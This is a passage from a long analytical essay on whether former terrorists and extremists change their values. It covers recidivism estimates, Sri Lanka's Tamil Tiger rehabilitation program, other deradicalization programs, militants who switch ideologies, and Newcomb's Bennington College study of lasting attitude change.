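The share of memoirs that describe a return to terrorism can be much higher than the share of people who return. Suppose that 1,000 people leave terrorism and 50 of them (5%) go back. If 20 of those 50 write a memoir but only 11 of the other 950 do, 20 of the 31 memoirs (65%) will describe a return. Some bias of this kind is bound to occur, since people who leave quietly seldom write memoirs.

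Sageman is right that 65% can't be the rate for terrorists in general, but Altier and colleagues may not have said it was. They describe the rates as relatively high in their sample and offer reasons for this. The objection applies more to Altier and Boyle's article, because it presents the percentages as an answer to how great the risk is.

But differences in who writes memoirs probably don't explain the whole gap between 65% and the official rates. If the true rate were 5%, people who went back would have to be about 35 times as likely to write a memoir as people who didn't. If it were 30%, they would have to be only about four times as likely, which is more plausible. The memoirs also cover activity that never led to a conviction, and most of the writers had neither been through a program nor been closely supervised after they stopped.

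Altier and Boyle think the low official rates in the United States and Britain are probably due to strict security measures, long American sentences and the short time since most prisoners were released. Boyle, Altier and Horgan also replied to Sageman in *On Re-engagement and Risk Factors* (2021). Vande Velde and Mine cite that reply as one of the few works to warn that official rates may be too low because follow-ups are short and some people die, emigrate or escape detection.

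The memoirs may be more useful for identifying who returns to terrorism than for estimating how many do. Altier and colleagues found that people were more likely to return if they still held radical beliefs or kept in touch with others involved in terrorism, and less likely as they grew older. After controlling for beliefs and contacts, they found that marriage, children and work did not generally reduce the risk in the short term.

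The finding about beliefs is the closest this research comes to evidence that values matter. But memoir writers, like religious converts, may remember their past beliefs in a way that fits what happened next, while their contacts and age are harder to misremember.

### Changed minds or lost opportunities

The register's 2.5% reconviction rate is consistent with almost any share of the 407 Belgian convicts still believing in the cause. Assuming that 60% still believed and that only believers returned to terrorism, about 4% of the believers were convicted again. If only 10% still believed, 24% of them were convicted again.

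Supervision could keep the reoffending rate low among people whose beliefs haven't changed. In Hodwitz's American data, 78% of offenders were sentenced to supervision after release, for nearly eight years on average. Hodwitz argues that authorities who catch people for using a computer or driving without a license would probably also notice a return to terrorism, and concludes that strict supervision is unnecessary. But someone who can't use a computer without risking arrest also has little chance to rejoin a movement, so a low rate under supervision doesn't show how many would reoffend without it.

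However, 183 of the Americans had been released by the end of 2010. Supervision must have ended for many of them by 2020, yet at most one person in the whole database had gone back to anything connected with terrorism after release. Supervision is therefore unlikely to be the only explanation. It can also fail, as when Sudesh Amman stabbed two people in London in 2020, within two weeks of leaving prison, while armed officers were following him.

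Age also lowers the rate. According to Altier and Boyle, the probability of returning to terrorism peaks in the mid-to-late twenties, starts to fall in the early thirties and drops below 20% by 45. A typical Belgian convict who offended at 25 and spent five years in prison would come out just as his risk was beginning to fall. He might have changed his values by then, or he might have less energy for a dangerous life.

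The state of the movement matters too, although its defeat doesn't always end people's involvement. In the memoirs, 12 periods of involvement ended with the group's defeat, and people went back after 66% of them, though 12 cases are too few to establish a rate. Altier and colleagues found lower rates of return when a whole group had chosen to disarm. This fits Northern Ireland, where only 5% of the released prisoners were rearrested within 13 years, although the peace agreement had not required them to give up their political aims.

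Some convicts may never have believed deeply in their cause. Radicalisation Research, a website that summarizes academic work, points out that not everyone who uses terrorist violence holds radical beliefs, and that attitudes predict behavior less well than one might expect. Altier and Boyle found in interviews that some members only pretended to believe because they wanted friends, money or excitement. Such a person may stop offending without changing his values.

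Members who did believe in the ideology often left for reasons other than losing faith in it. In Altier's 2021 summary of the memoir research, loss of faith played a large role in only 16% of exits. More often, people burned out or became disillusioned with their leaders, their group's strategy or their daily tasks. People can therefore leave without giving up the ideology, though giving it up seems to help them stay out.

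A new war tests former militants more harshly than ordinary life after prison, because it offers them a cause like the old one and a place to fight for it. Most of Renard's 27 returners had at least one offense connected with the war in Syria, usually their second. Renard asks whether some of them would have reoffended without the war. If not, their old commitment had lasted through years when they had no recorded offenses.

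His overall rate of 4.8% probably understates the effect, because for many of the 557, Syria was the reason for their first conviction rather than a chance to reoffend. People who had already been convicted and were free when the war began are a more informative group. Researchers could ask those who stayed at home whether they had wanted to go.

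## Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers and the evidence for deradicalization programs

In Sri Lanka, a team of psychologists asked hundreds of detained Tamil Tigers directly whether they still supported violence, which conviction records can't show. The psychologists asked early in a state rehabilitation program and again about a year later. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE) had fought since 1983 for a separate state for the Tamil minority in majority-Sinhalese Sri Lanka. They used suicide bombers as well as regular troops, and the Sri Lankan military destroyed them in May 2009.

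### Who entered the program

According to IPS's *From Tigers to Barbers* (2014), close to 12,000 LTTE members surrendered or were captured, and the state had released more than 11,800 of them by June 2014. Wickramasinghe (2026), in *What has a little known post war rehabilitation programme for former combatants in Sri Lanka accomplished*, reports that 12,196 people had completed the rehabilitation program when it ended in 2021. The course nominally lasted a year, but the Sunday Observer's *Sri Lanka's success story* says that stays ranged from three months to about two years. Former fighters had little choice about attending. IRIN's *Sri Lanka* explains that those who completed the program could receive an amnesty, while anyone else faced terrorism charges.

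Many of these people had never been committed militants. *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, a critique on the website of the Tamil diaspora organization Ilankai Tamil Sangam, says officials in the postwar internment camps told people to surrender if they had spent "even a day" with the LTTE. The Tigers had forced some of them to join. The government itself considered only 1,351 detainees, about 11%, to have been leaders or heavily involved in operations.

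Wickramasinghe interviewed two graduates who illustrate the problem. Kopiga (not her real name) joined the Tigers at 16, a few months before their defeat. She studied for her school-leaving exams in the program and now works for the police under mostly Sinhalese superiors. The police accused Thayaparan, a medical volunteer at a government hospital, of helping the Tigers. He spent about seven years in prison before entering the program in 2016. Both say the program changed how they saw other people, but neither had spent years fighting for the cause.

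Hettiarachchi's *Rehabilitation to deradicalise detainees and inmates* describes a program with six components, plus a seventh that prepared communities to take detainees back. Detainees could study school subjects, train for about 15 trades, see counselors, play sports, and practice art or yoga. Staff took them on trips to the Sinhalese south and arranged cricket matches there. Successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars, spoke to them about how to get ahead without violence. The authorities kept leaders apart from followers. However, Ilankai Tamil Sangam cites an independent survey in which detainees said they spent most of their time working or waiting for the next interrogation.

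### Full and minimal rehabilitation

The main study of the program is *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2017), which Webber, Chernikova and colleagues call the first empirical assessment of a deradicalization program. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* reports that they compared 490 former Tigers who received the full program with 111 who received a minimal version. At the beginning and end of the year, the detainees answered five questions about their support for violent extremism and 11 about feelings of shame, humiliation and insignificance. Support for extremism fell more in the full program than in the minimal one.

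Suppose that support for violence falls by 1 point on some scale among people in the full program and by 0.3 points among the others. The estimated effect of the full program is the difference, 0.7 points. Unlike a simple before-and-after study, this comparison removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the LTTE's defeat, being a year older, or a general wariness of telling jailers that one supports their enemy.

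Nobody assigned detainees to the two versions of the program at random, so the groups themselves may have differed. In an earlier paper on this research, *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues (2014) reported that the control group came from one facility and resembled the other detainees on many relevant characteristics. After about nine months, support for armed struggle had fallen significantly in the program group and had not changed in the control group. But if the control group in the final study also came from one facility, harsher guards, worse food or more pessimism about release there could have produced the same result.

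With 490 people in one group and 111 in the other, a difference of only about 0.2 standard deviations would be statistically significant. A change that small could be useful across thousands of people, but it would not mean that most of them had turned against violence.

In a second study, Webber and colleagues compared 179 released participants with 144 matched members of the Tamil community who had not taken part in the uprising. The former Tigers expressed less extremism, which Pacific Standard takes as a sign that the change lasted.

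That conclusion depends on an assumption about what the former Tigers believed before rehabilitation. Some may have disliked the LTTE before they entered a center, because it had conscripted them or because they had seen the war as fighters. A civilian could more easily keep a romantic view of the struggle. The 179 were also fewer than 2% of the program's graduates, so the result depends heavily on who was willing to talk to researchers.

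### The wish to matter

Kruglanski and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the later study, have a theory of why such a program would work. They argue that people need to feel significant, meaning that they matter and have others' respect. Humiliation, bereavement or the chance to become a hero can make this need urgent. An ideology then presents violence as the way to satisfy it, and comrades confirm the message. As commitment to the cause grows, family, work and even survival count for less. One member of the Black Tigers, the LTTE's suicide squad, told the researchers about reaching a stage of having "no love for myself".

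In The Irish Times' *Sri Lanka's former Tamil Tigers choose to not look back in anger*, a former recruit called Punithan describes the attraction. He joined at 14, and after one successful operation the movement's leader sent for him and gave him a rifle, which he thought of as a prize. According to Kruglanski and colleagues' theory, a trade certificate or a business can meet the same need as the rifle. IPS describes a former fighter who became a popular barber and likes to discuss his plans for the shop but says little about the war.

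The surveys fit the theory. According to the McCain Institute, participants felt less insignificant after rehabilitation, and this was associated with lower support for extremism and less nostalgia for their time in the group. In another survey of detained Tigers, those who had recently felt more anger, shame or insignificance were more likely to support violence and to have engaged in it.

But those feelings could be a by-product. A detainee nearing release will probably feel less ashamed and more hopeful, and may also become more careful about what he says, without one change causing the other. To isolate the effect of significance, researchers would have to compare courses that earn people respect with equally pleasant activities that don't. The concept is also very broad. Kruglanski and colleagues count revenge, feminism and love of a leader as forms of the quest for significance, which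 makes it hard to think of a motive that would contradict their theory.

If they are right, the program may not have changed what participants cared about most. Someone who wanted respect and found it first in the LTTE and then in a barber's shop has kept the same goal and changed the means. Participants could also give up violence and still want a Tamil state. Kruglanski and colleagues quote a former member of the Basque group ETA who had concluded that "a handful of kill-happy morons" would never win independence. He had changed his mind about what violence could achieve, but the five questions on extremism would not necessarily have distinguished him from someone who had come to think killing was wrong.

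The theory also implies that people can relapse if their new source of respect fails. One graduate, a 34-year-old named Raja, told IRIN that he didn't regret the loss of the LTTE but was struggling to make a living and wanted more support. Kruglanski and colleagues say that whether the change lasts should depend on who influences people after they go home.

### Answers given to the winning side

The detainees answered questions about violence while the army that had defeated them decided when they could leave, so an incriminating answer could have been dangerous. Ilankai Tamil Sangam reports that rehabilitation center staff were present when the researchers collected their data, that detainees had no lawyers or complaints process, and that the criteria for release were unclear.

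Both groups were in custody, so fear alone would not explain why answers changed more in the full program. But the full program could have made people better at giving the expected answers. A detainee who spends a year with counselors and mentors learns how a rehabilitated person talks, just as members of religious groups learn to tell the kind of conversion story their group expects.

The second study also has this problem, although its participants were free. Many former detainees had to report regularly to the authorities, who also visited their homes unannounced. Other Tamils also lived under a heavy military presence, but they had less reason to think that a careless answer would send them back to a camp.

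The human rights criticism is much more serious than the doubts about data. United Nations investigators identified eight rehabilitation centers as sites of abuse, including torture and sexual violence. Civil society groups documented dozens of cases of torture, and some detainees said the authorities held them beyond the two-year legal maximum. None of the 12 detainees surveyed in January 2012 knew they had any choice about being there. Ilankai Tamil Sangam asks whether people in that position could consent to take part in research at all.

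Ilankai Tamil Sangam, a Tamil advocacy group, also questions the researchers' independence. The researchers' article says the people who carried out the research were not affiliated with the government. But a 2013 report called one co-author, Rohan Gunaratna, an adviser on the rehabilitation program, and another source says that a second co-author, Malkanthi Hettiarachchi, had led it. The group is not neutral, but these links would matter whoever pointed them out. The researchers had wide access to the centers, while the authorities routinely turned the Red Cross away.

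Abuse is also a problem for the theory. If humiliation pushes people toward extremism, as the theory holds, a center that tortured its inmates should have made them more extreme, at least in private. One of the researchers, Jocelyn Bélanger, credits the program's success to the "dignity and respect" that detainees received. Thayaparan also says that senior officers treated him with dignity. Treatment may have varied between centers, and the researchers may have worked mostly in the better ones. But where abuse did occur, a fall in declared support for violence probably reflects fear more than a change in beliefs.

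The best remedy would be to interview graduates again many years later, somewhere they felt safe. Robert Jay Lifton could do this with Westerners who had left China. He found that several who sounded half converted at the border no longer did a few years later. But most former Tigers still live under the state that detained them. The activist Dayani Panagoda, who used to work for the government's peace secretariat, told Wickramasinghe that nobody has properly monitored them since 2015.

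### No movement to rejoin

Major General Dharshana Hettiarachchi, a former head of the program, says that none of its graduates has gone back to militancy. Even if he is right, one would expect the same result whether or not the program worked, because the LTTE no longer exists in Sri Lanka and Tamils who never went through rehabilitation have not started another war either.

Daily FT's *Addressing psychological needs vital* says the program succeeded partly because militancy was no longer an option, which left detainees more open to other ways of earning respect. A study of prisons in 15 countries, summarized in *Terrorist de-radicalization shows promise, comprehensive study finds* (2010), similarly found that programs work best once the militants have lost political momentum.

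But defeat can't fully explain the survey results, because the control group had lost the same war and its support for armed struggle did not change over nine months. Perhaps defeat makes a program more effective without changing many minds by itself.

Webber and colleagues found that participants who had kept in touch with other former fighters expressed significantly more extremism, and the researchers thought these participants might radicalize again if someone revived the call for a separate state. The contact may sustain extremist views, or people who still hold those views may be more likely to stay in touch. *Why People Enter and Embrace Violent Groups* notes that the LTTE's overseas networks survived the war, so a separatist revival is at least conceivable. Nobody can know how many former Tigers would support one until it happens.

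### Saudi Arabia, Germany and England

Few other programs have even this much evidence. In Saudi Arabia's program, one of the best known, clerics argue with prisoners that Islam forbids attacks on civilians, and families take part. After prison, a halfway house helps participants return to society with religious lectures, art therapy and vocational support, according to *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*, a review of 34 programs.

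Saudi officials at first claimed that hardly anyone relapsed. By 2010 they said that about a fifth of the Saudis who had come back from Guantánamo had returned to militancy after rehabilitation, as had about a tenth of other participants. One graduate, Said al-Shihri, became deputy leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. American intelligence has confirmed that 17% of all released Guantánamo detainees returned to militancy. The Saudi rate for Guantánamo returnees is similar, so it provides no evidence that the program made a difference. The lower figure for other participants has no comparison group, and outsiders can't check it.

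EXIT-Deutschland helps people leave the German far right. Bernd Wagner, a former police criminologist, and Ingo Hasselbach, a former neo-Nazi leader, founded it in 2000. Its staff help with safety, work and new contacts, and expect people to examine their ideology. The organization says it has helped more than 500 people and that only about 3% have gone back. But the figure is self-reported, and people come to the organization because they already want to leave, so most of them might have stayed out with less help. Exit-Sweden, an older and similar program, is one of only three in the review of 34 that clearly operated outside custody.

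In England and Wales, prison psychologists developed the Healthy Identity Intervention for people convicted of extremist offenses. A trained facilitator, usually working with one prisoner at a time, explores what the prisoner gained from the extremist group and how he might build an identity that doesn't depend on it. Pilots ran in 2010 and 2011, but the prison service didn't publish an interim outcome evaluation until 2023. The 3% reconviction rate among British terrorism prisoners released between 2013 and 2019 is weak evidence of the program's effect, because it combines prisoners who took the course with those who didn't.

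### Usman Khan

Usman Khan took that course. Police arrested him in 2010, when he was 19, as part of a group that had discussed bombing the London Stock Exchange and planned a training camp in Kashmir. In prison he also joined Learning Together, a University of Cambridge program in which prisoners and students took classes together. The law required his release in December 2018, halfway through his sentence. He then met mentors under a separate government program for terrorism offenders, and Learning Together presented him as one of its successes.

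On November 29, 2019, Khan attended a Learning Together event at Fishmongers' Hall in London and fatally stabbed Jack Merritt, who worked for the program, and Saskia Jones, who had volunteered for it. Police shot Khan dead on London Bridge. In 2021 an inquest jury found that his image as a "poster boy" had helped blind people to the danger he posed. Around the time of his release, MI5 had received intelligence that he might return to terrorism.

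Khan may have been pretending throughout. Or he may have partly changed in prison and then changed back during the months he lived alone without a job, when Kruglanski and colleagues' theory would predict a relapse. His behavior with the staff looked much the same in either case. He would almost certainly have given reassuring answers to a questionnaire about extremism in the summer of 2019. His case shows how badly self-reports can fail, but not how often, because nobody hears about the graduates who meant what they said.

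### What the recent reviews found

Evidence from many programs has not yet settled what the individual studies leave open. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on programs that tailor support to each person. It found 47 studies of how staff ran such programs, but no sufficiently rigorous experiments or quasi-experiments on whether the programs worked.

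*Preventing/Countering Violent Extremism Systematic Mixed Methods Review* (Baumgardner-Zuzik, DeYoung and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the American aid agency USAID, applied looser standards. Its evidence on prison programs came from seven studies, only one of which was quasi-experimental. The only randomized trial it lists, across all types of program, concerned the communities that receive former extremists. The review found some support for long and frequent contact between offenders and staff. However, offenders who cooperate for years may differ from those who drop out, so the contact may not have caused the improvement.

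Many programs don't collect the information a better review would need. Maiberg (2026), in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?*, reports that only about half of practitioners assess clients' progress with standard tools or criteria fixed in advance. She interviewed 12 providers in Europe and North America, four of them former extremists, and found that they differed in their methods, what they meant by key terms and whether they measured their impact. Success rates can't be compared if one program counts a client as a success when he finds a job and another only when he renounces his beliefs.

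### Does arguing about ideology help?

*Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* provides the most direct evidence on ideology. Tertiary prevention means work with people who are already radicalized. Of the 11,836 studies screened, all published up to 2019, 17 had a sufficiently robust evaluation. On average, attempts to change beliefs were harder to carry out and less effective than help with leaving a group and rejoining society. Education, job training and socializing succeeded more often than religious education or online arguments against violent ideologies. Studies from 2020 to 2024 had largely similar findings.

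According to the review, serious flaws in the 17 studies limit confidence in these conclusions. Comparing the two approaches across different programs is also a problem, because helping a man find work and stay away from his old group is easier than changing his convictions, and success is easier to see. Governments may also send clerics mainly to the prisoners with the strongest convictions, which could make arguing about ideology look ineffective even if it helped.

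Speckhard (2020) argues that deradicalization should remain a key part of programs for terrorism prisoners, because groups such as ISIS and al-Qaeda pose a challenge that is at least partly ideological. The memoir research gives her some support, since people who kept their radical beliefs were more likely to return to terrorism. But this doesn't show that a prison program can change those beliefs, or that argument is the way to do it. Baumgardner-Zuzik and colleagues found that religious mentoring seemed to help prisoners because it made them feel that staff cared about them, so patient mentoring in something non-religious, such as football, might have had the same effect.

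A prison service could test whether ideological work adds anything by giving everyone practical help and randomly choosing who also meets a cleric or mentor to discuss beliefs. Sri Lanka's program can't be used to settle the question, because it had no religious counterargument to offer against a nationalist movement and relied mainly on courses, counseling and contact with other people. When Thayaparan explains what changed his view of society, he mentions the counseling and lessons in aluminum fitting and IT. He doesn't describe anyone talking him out of an ideology, though as a hospital volunteer he may not have had one.

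## Militants who adopt an opposing ideology

Someone who gives up a violent ideology may adopt another one. The German lawyer Horst Mahler helped found the Red Army Faction (RAF), a far-left group that killed 34 people, according to AP's *Horst Mahler, a German Holocaust denier who was once a far-left militant* (2025). When he died in July 2025, at 89, he was one of Germany's best-known neo-Nazis.

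Horst Mahler changed political camps several times. Fischer's biographical study *Horst Mahler* describes how he grew up in a Nazi family, briefly joined East Germany's communist youth organization, and in 1955 joined a dueling fraternity in West Berlin. A year later he left it for the Social Democrats, and by the mid-1960s he was a Leninist. He became the protest movement's lawyer, and his clients included the Nazi hunter Beate Klarsfeld. In 1970 he took part in the Red Army Faction's bank robberies and was soon in prison, where he joined a Maoist party, criticized left-wing terrorism and finally renounced Marxism-Leninism. He stayed out of politics in the 1980s, reappeared on the far right in 1997, and was denying the Holocaust by 2003.

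Much of his doctrine had changed. The German nation replaced the working class in it, and although he had once defended Klarsfeld, he came to call Hitler the savior of the German people. He also gave up violence, and his later crimes were speeches, writings and Nazi salutes.

But Fischer finds hostility to America and to Jews in every phase of Mahler's politics, though on the radical left hostility to Jews mostly took the form of hostility to Israel. Mahler also remained willing to suffer for a cause. In 1975 kidnappers demanded his release in exchange for a Berlin politician, but he chose to stay in prison. The broadcaster DW reports that forty years later, after serving time for Holocaust denial, he spoke frequently at neo-Nazi rallies during 18 months of freedom.

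Mahler claimed to have been consistent. In a 1998 declaration, he and two other veterans of the student movement said the movement had stood for every people's right to liberate itself, not for communism. In 2007 he said guilt had been his problem and had determined his whole life. Fischer similarly argues that Mahler was always trying to relieve Germans of guilt for the Nazis' crimes.

Mahler had a motive for this account because, as a former Marxist, he had to reassure his new comrades. Fischer's evidence of continuity also depends partly on a broad concept of "structural" antisemitism. This concept covers worldviews that set good against an essentially evil enemy, blame conspirators for society's troubles and divide people into fixed collectives. Many Marxists could have met that description without becoming Nazis. Otto Schily, who came from the same movement and represented Mahler in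 court, became Germany's interior minister. He called Mahler's development a "tragedy".

### Hoffer's interchangeable followers

In *The True Believer* (1951), Eric Hoffer, a self-educated San Francisco dockworker, offered an explanation that fits Mahler's change of sides. He argued that mass movements compete for the same frustrated people, who want to escape an unwanted self by joining a cause, and that someone ready to join one movement is usually ready to join any other. A fanatic, he wrote, "cannot be convinced but only converted", and finds it easier to switch to an opposing cause than to become a moderate.

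Hoffer relied on historical anecdotes, and some are doubtful. He cites Hitler's supposed remark that a Communist would always become a Nazi but a Social Democratic official never would. The remark comes from Hermann Rauschning's record of his conversations with Hitler, which many historians consider unreliable. Mahler doesn't fit the theory perfectly, because about twenty years passed between his break with Marxism-Leninism and his move to the far right.

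Germans moved between the Nazis and the Communists before the Second World War, and doctrine mattered to at least some of them. In *From Traitor to Zealot* (2021), Daniel Koehler describes Herbert Crüger, who joined the Hitler Youth in 1931. By his own account, Crüger wanted social justice, a national revolution and an end to capitalism. He followed a dissident Nazi, Otto Strasser, out of the party, called himself a "National Communist" for a time, and joined the Communists after studying their literature and debating with them. If his memoir is accurate, he changed parties to pursue much the same goals.

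### Koehler's side-switchers

Koehler, a German specialist in deradicalization, studied people who moved between extremist movements hostile to each other. His book examines 14 of them at length. Three went from the far left to the far right, six went from the far right to the far left, and five became Islamist extremists, four of whom came from the far right. Koehler found almost nobody who had left Islamist extremism for the far left or the far right.

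The six who moved left include three Britons, Ray Hill, Tim Hepple and Matthew Collins, who became informants against the far right. Someone can help antifascists expose neo-Nazis without becoming an extremist again, so these three may have more in common with former white supremacists who take up anti-racist work than with Mahler.

Militants gave different reasons for switching depending on the ideology they adopted. Koehler reports in the chapter *Nation, Race, and Anti-Semitism* that most of those who joined the far right spoke of antisemitism, nationalism and conspiracy theories. Those who joined the far left usually described bad relationships with their old comrades, or guilt that made them want to help destroy the far right. Some had come to see the struggle for a strong nation as part of a struggle against imperialism. Converts to Islamist extremism were often fascinated by violence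 and masculinity and wanted to belong to a stronger community.

Koehler argues that ideology does matter. He says the two movements usually share a particular enemy, which gives the switcher a way to explain himself to his new comrades. In *Fluidity of the Fringes*, Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman find the same overlap between neo-Nazism and militant Islamism, which both treat Jews as an enemy. Some of the people they discuss embraced both ideologies at once, so they hadn't replaced one with the other.

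Shared enemies can explain a switch without reference to temperament. Suppose a neo-Nazi decides that his comrades are weak and meets Islamists who also hate Jews. He has to change many beliefs to join them, but he can keep his hatred of Jews, which matters most to him. On this view, Mahler's antisemitism and anti-Americanism would be enough to explain where he ended up, but not why he went there when most of his old comrades didn't.

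However, as Koehler acknowledges, switchers' accounts of what happened are unreliable. A newcomer from the opposing side has to persuade his new group that he isn't a spy or an opportunist, and may claim that he always hated the people they hate.

Some switchers had little interest in doctrine to begin with. Beate Zschäpe belonged to a left-wing punk group in East Germany as a teenager and took part in an attack on a youth club where neo-Nazis met. At 16 she fell in love with Uwe Mundlos, who was drifting into the neo-Nazi scene, and she soon followed. She, Mundlos and Uwe Böhnhardt later formed the core of the National Socialist Underground, a terrorist cell. In 2018 a court convicted her of ten murders. Koehler thinks that she and Mundlos had been looking for friends, status and adventure on the left and were never committed to its ideas. Personal ties also matter when the ideology stays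 much the same. *Why Jihadis Switch* (Chernov Hwang, 2025) attributes moves between Islamist groups in Indonesia to social ties, ideological affinity and opportunity.

### Authoritarianism on the left and right

If Hoffer is right, committed members of opposing movements should resemble each other psychologically. The psychologist Bob Altemeyer developed the standard questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, which measures submission to established authorities, aggression on their behalf and attachment to convention. By "right-wing" he meant loyalty to whoever is in charge. McFarland, Ageyev and Abalakina (1992) found that high scorers in the Soviet Union tended to support communist norms. People with the same disposition can therefore support very different doctrines.

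But revolutionaries defy the established authorities, so in *The Authoritarian Specter* (1996) Altemeyer introduced a second scale, for people who submit to revolutionary leaders. He found no high scorers among the Canadian students and parents he tested, but this group was unlikely to include many revolutionaries. Van Hiel, Duriez and Kossowska (2006) later found some left-wing authoritarians among far-left activists in Belgium.

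Costello, Bowes and colleagues made the strongest case that left-wing and right-wing authoritarians share a temperament in *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism* (2022), which used six samples with 7,258 people. They measured left-wing authoritarianism as hostility to people at the top of society, rejection of traditional values, and support for censorship. The two kinds of authoritarian had many personality traits and motives in common, and left-wing authoritarianism was strongly associated with taking part in political violence. But left-wing authoritarians were less dogmatic and less rigid in their thinking than right-wing ones, so the two groups were least alike in the traits that seem most typical of fanatics.

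The psychologist John Jost and other critics think researchers exaggerate the similarity between left and right. Someone can also score high partly because of radical economic opinions, since one question is whether the rich should lose their belongings and status. Neither scale shows whether a person would keep the same score after changing sides.

### Rigid thinking at both extremes

Other researchers use tasks unrelated to politics to measure how people think. In *The Partisan Mind* (2020), Zmigrod, Rentfrow and Robbins gave more than 700 Americans three tests of mental flexibility, including one in which participants sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning. The people most strongly attached to either the Democrats or the Republicans did worse on all three tests than people with weaker attachments.

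With a sample that large, a correlation as small as 0.07 would be statistically significant, so the finding doesn't by itself show that strong partisans think very differently from other people. Even if the correlation were 0.2, only 56% of the more partisan half would also be in the more rigid half, compared with 50% by chance. The participants were ordinary voters, who may differ from people who join a terrorist group.

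Other studies give partial support. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018) asked people to judge which of two patches contained more dots. Those with radical political views on either side were worse at recognizing their mistakes, and the result held in a second sample. Harris and Van Bavel (2021) repeated an earlier American survey on dogmatism and, unlike the original, found more of it at both political extremes, though conservatives were still more dogmatic than liberals overall. A 2023 meta-analysis by Costello and colleagues, with data on more than 187,000 people, found that the link between conservatism and rigidity varied enormously with the measure and the sample. Social conservatism was consistently linked to rigidity, while economic conservatism mostly was not.

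Rigidity is also an odd explanation for switching sides. People do well on the card test by dropping a rule when it stops working, so someone who does badly on it should find it harder than others to abandon an ideology. In his foreword to Koehler's book, the psychologist John Horgan asks how mental rigidity can coexist with so much ideological flexibility.

The University of Oslo's *Extremist Side-Switching as Failed De-Radicalization* suggests that militants who switch sides change what they believe but not how they think. Devon Arthurs went from the American far right to radical Islamism and in 2017, at 18, killed two roommates for ridiculing his conversion. He may have kept dividing the world into friends and enemies while changing his mind about who they were. This is a hypothesis, and the article acknowledges that extremist beliefs may produce rigid thinking rather than result from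 it. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to measure how militants think before and after they switch.

### How common switching is

Militants who switch sides are a poor test of whether a style of commitment outlasts a doctrine, because researchers count someone as a switcher only if he remains an extremist. They count a militant who gives up black-and-white thinking along with his ideology as deradicalized. Silke Maier-Witt, who took part in the RAF's most notorious kidnapping in 1977, later trained as a psychologist and did peace work in Kosovo. Like Mahler, she left the RAF, but she did not join an opposing organization, and she is much less well known than he is.

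Zeal that looks like a lasting trait may also come from the new group. Koehler suggests that a defector has to seem more committed than anyone else to earn his new comrades' trust, which can push him to greater extremes. Koehler also finds the far right more welcoming to former enemies than the far left or Islamist groups, and more willing to give them influence. A convert to the far right may be rewarded for his fervor.

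The only rough figure on how often people switch comes from an American database, Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS). Koehler found that 65 of its 2,226 extremists, or 2.9%, had previously followed another ideology or movement. This count probably omits some earlier commitments and may include some that were not hostile to the later one. The database has since grown to 3,203 people (Jensen, Kane and Akers, 2023).

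The 2.9% is the share of extremists who had come from another extreme, not the share of people leaving a movement who join another extreme. If 1,000 of the other people in the database eventually left extremism for good, the 65 switchers would be 6% of the 1,065 leavers. If only 300 did, switchers would be 18%. Switchers would be a majority only if fewer than 65 of the others left for good, which is hard to believe.

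Of the 65 switchers, 25 had moved to the far right, 18 to Islamism, 17 to the far left and five to single-issue extremism. This distribution did not differ significantly from that of other extremists, so it neither confirms nor rules out Koehler's impression that some routes are easier than others. He also found that 42% of the switchers had a record of abuse, trauma or psychological problems, compared with 19% of the rest. Some people may therefore switch because their lives are unstable rather than because they have a fanatical temperament, but the database doesn't show whether the problems came before the switch.

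### Doctrine and style of commitment

Switching shows that people can replace a doctrine for which they once risked prison or death. In the concluding chapter of his book, Koehler writes that switchers keep core elements such as antisemitism or nationalism, and that most fail to leave extremism altogether because they still want to oppose the mainstream or an old enemy. Mahler kept his enemies and his willingness to sacrifice himself when he gave up Marxism. In cases like his, the way a person commits to a cause seems to go deeper than the creed. Similarly, religious converts' traits change less than their beliefs, and former white supremacists can have hostile reactions they no longer endorse. But this way of committing may persist partly because the person still has the same enemies. Many people who leave extremism become moderates, which suggests that it can change too.

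## Bennington College graduates: friends, spouses and lasting change

Extremists who switch sides usually gain new comrades along with a new doctrine, so it is hard to tell how much their outlook depends on the company they keep. The American social psychologist Theodore Newcomb had a better chance to study this in the 1930s at Bennington, a new women's college in rural Vermont. Most students came from rich, conservative families, but hardly any of the teachers were conservative. Newcomb tested the women's political attitudes while they were at the college, between the ages of about 18 and 22, and he and others questioned them again in middle age and around retirement.

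### Four years at the college

Newcomb's questionnaire measured what he called political and economic progressivism, with questions on issues such as unemployment relief and the rights of organized labor. He also asked students whom they supported in the 1936 presidential election. Among first-year students, 62% supported the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 43% of second-years and about 15% of juniors and seniors. Nine percent of first-years and 30% of juniors and seniors supported the Socialist or Communist candidate. In every year group, 60% to 70% of the students' parents preferred Landon.

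The country's mood can't explain these differences, because Newcomb asked everyone at the same time. For dropouts alone to lower Landon's share from 62% among first-years to 15%, about 55 of every 62 of his supporters would have had to leave. Newcomb also tested the same women repeatedly. According to seminar notes posted under the heading *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008), students became more liberal as they went through college, whichever year they had entered.

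Not every student changed. In a later analysis, 60% of women with conservative parents reportedly stayed Republican, while 90% of those from liberal families stayed liberal. The 60% may include first-year students, whom the college had had little time to influence.

The students who changed most were the most involved in college life and the most respected by their peers, as the political scientist Philip Converse reports in *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, a memoir of his colleague. Liberal students were more likely to be leaders, and women tended to name more liberal classmates as their closer friends.

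Newcomb had joined the Socialist Party during the Depression, and at Bennington he organized student political groups and a teachers' union, so some students may have told him what they thought he wanted to hear. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, pointed out that some people outwardly conform to their group's norms without accepting them. Students who were only conforming should have gone back to their parents' politics once they left Bennington.

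### Twenty-five and fifty years later

Most of the graduates did not go back to their earlier views. Newcomb studied the same women again in about 1960, and Converse calls the stability of their attitudes impressive. This stability was as clear among those who had become liberal at college as among those who had arrived liberal. If Bennington had merely suppressed the first group's earlier conservatism, those women should have drifted to the right more than the others did.

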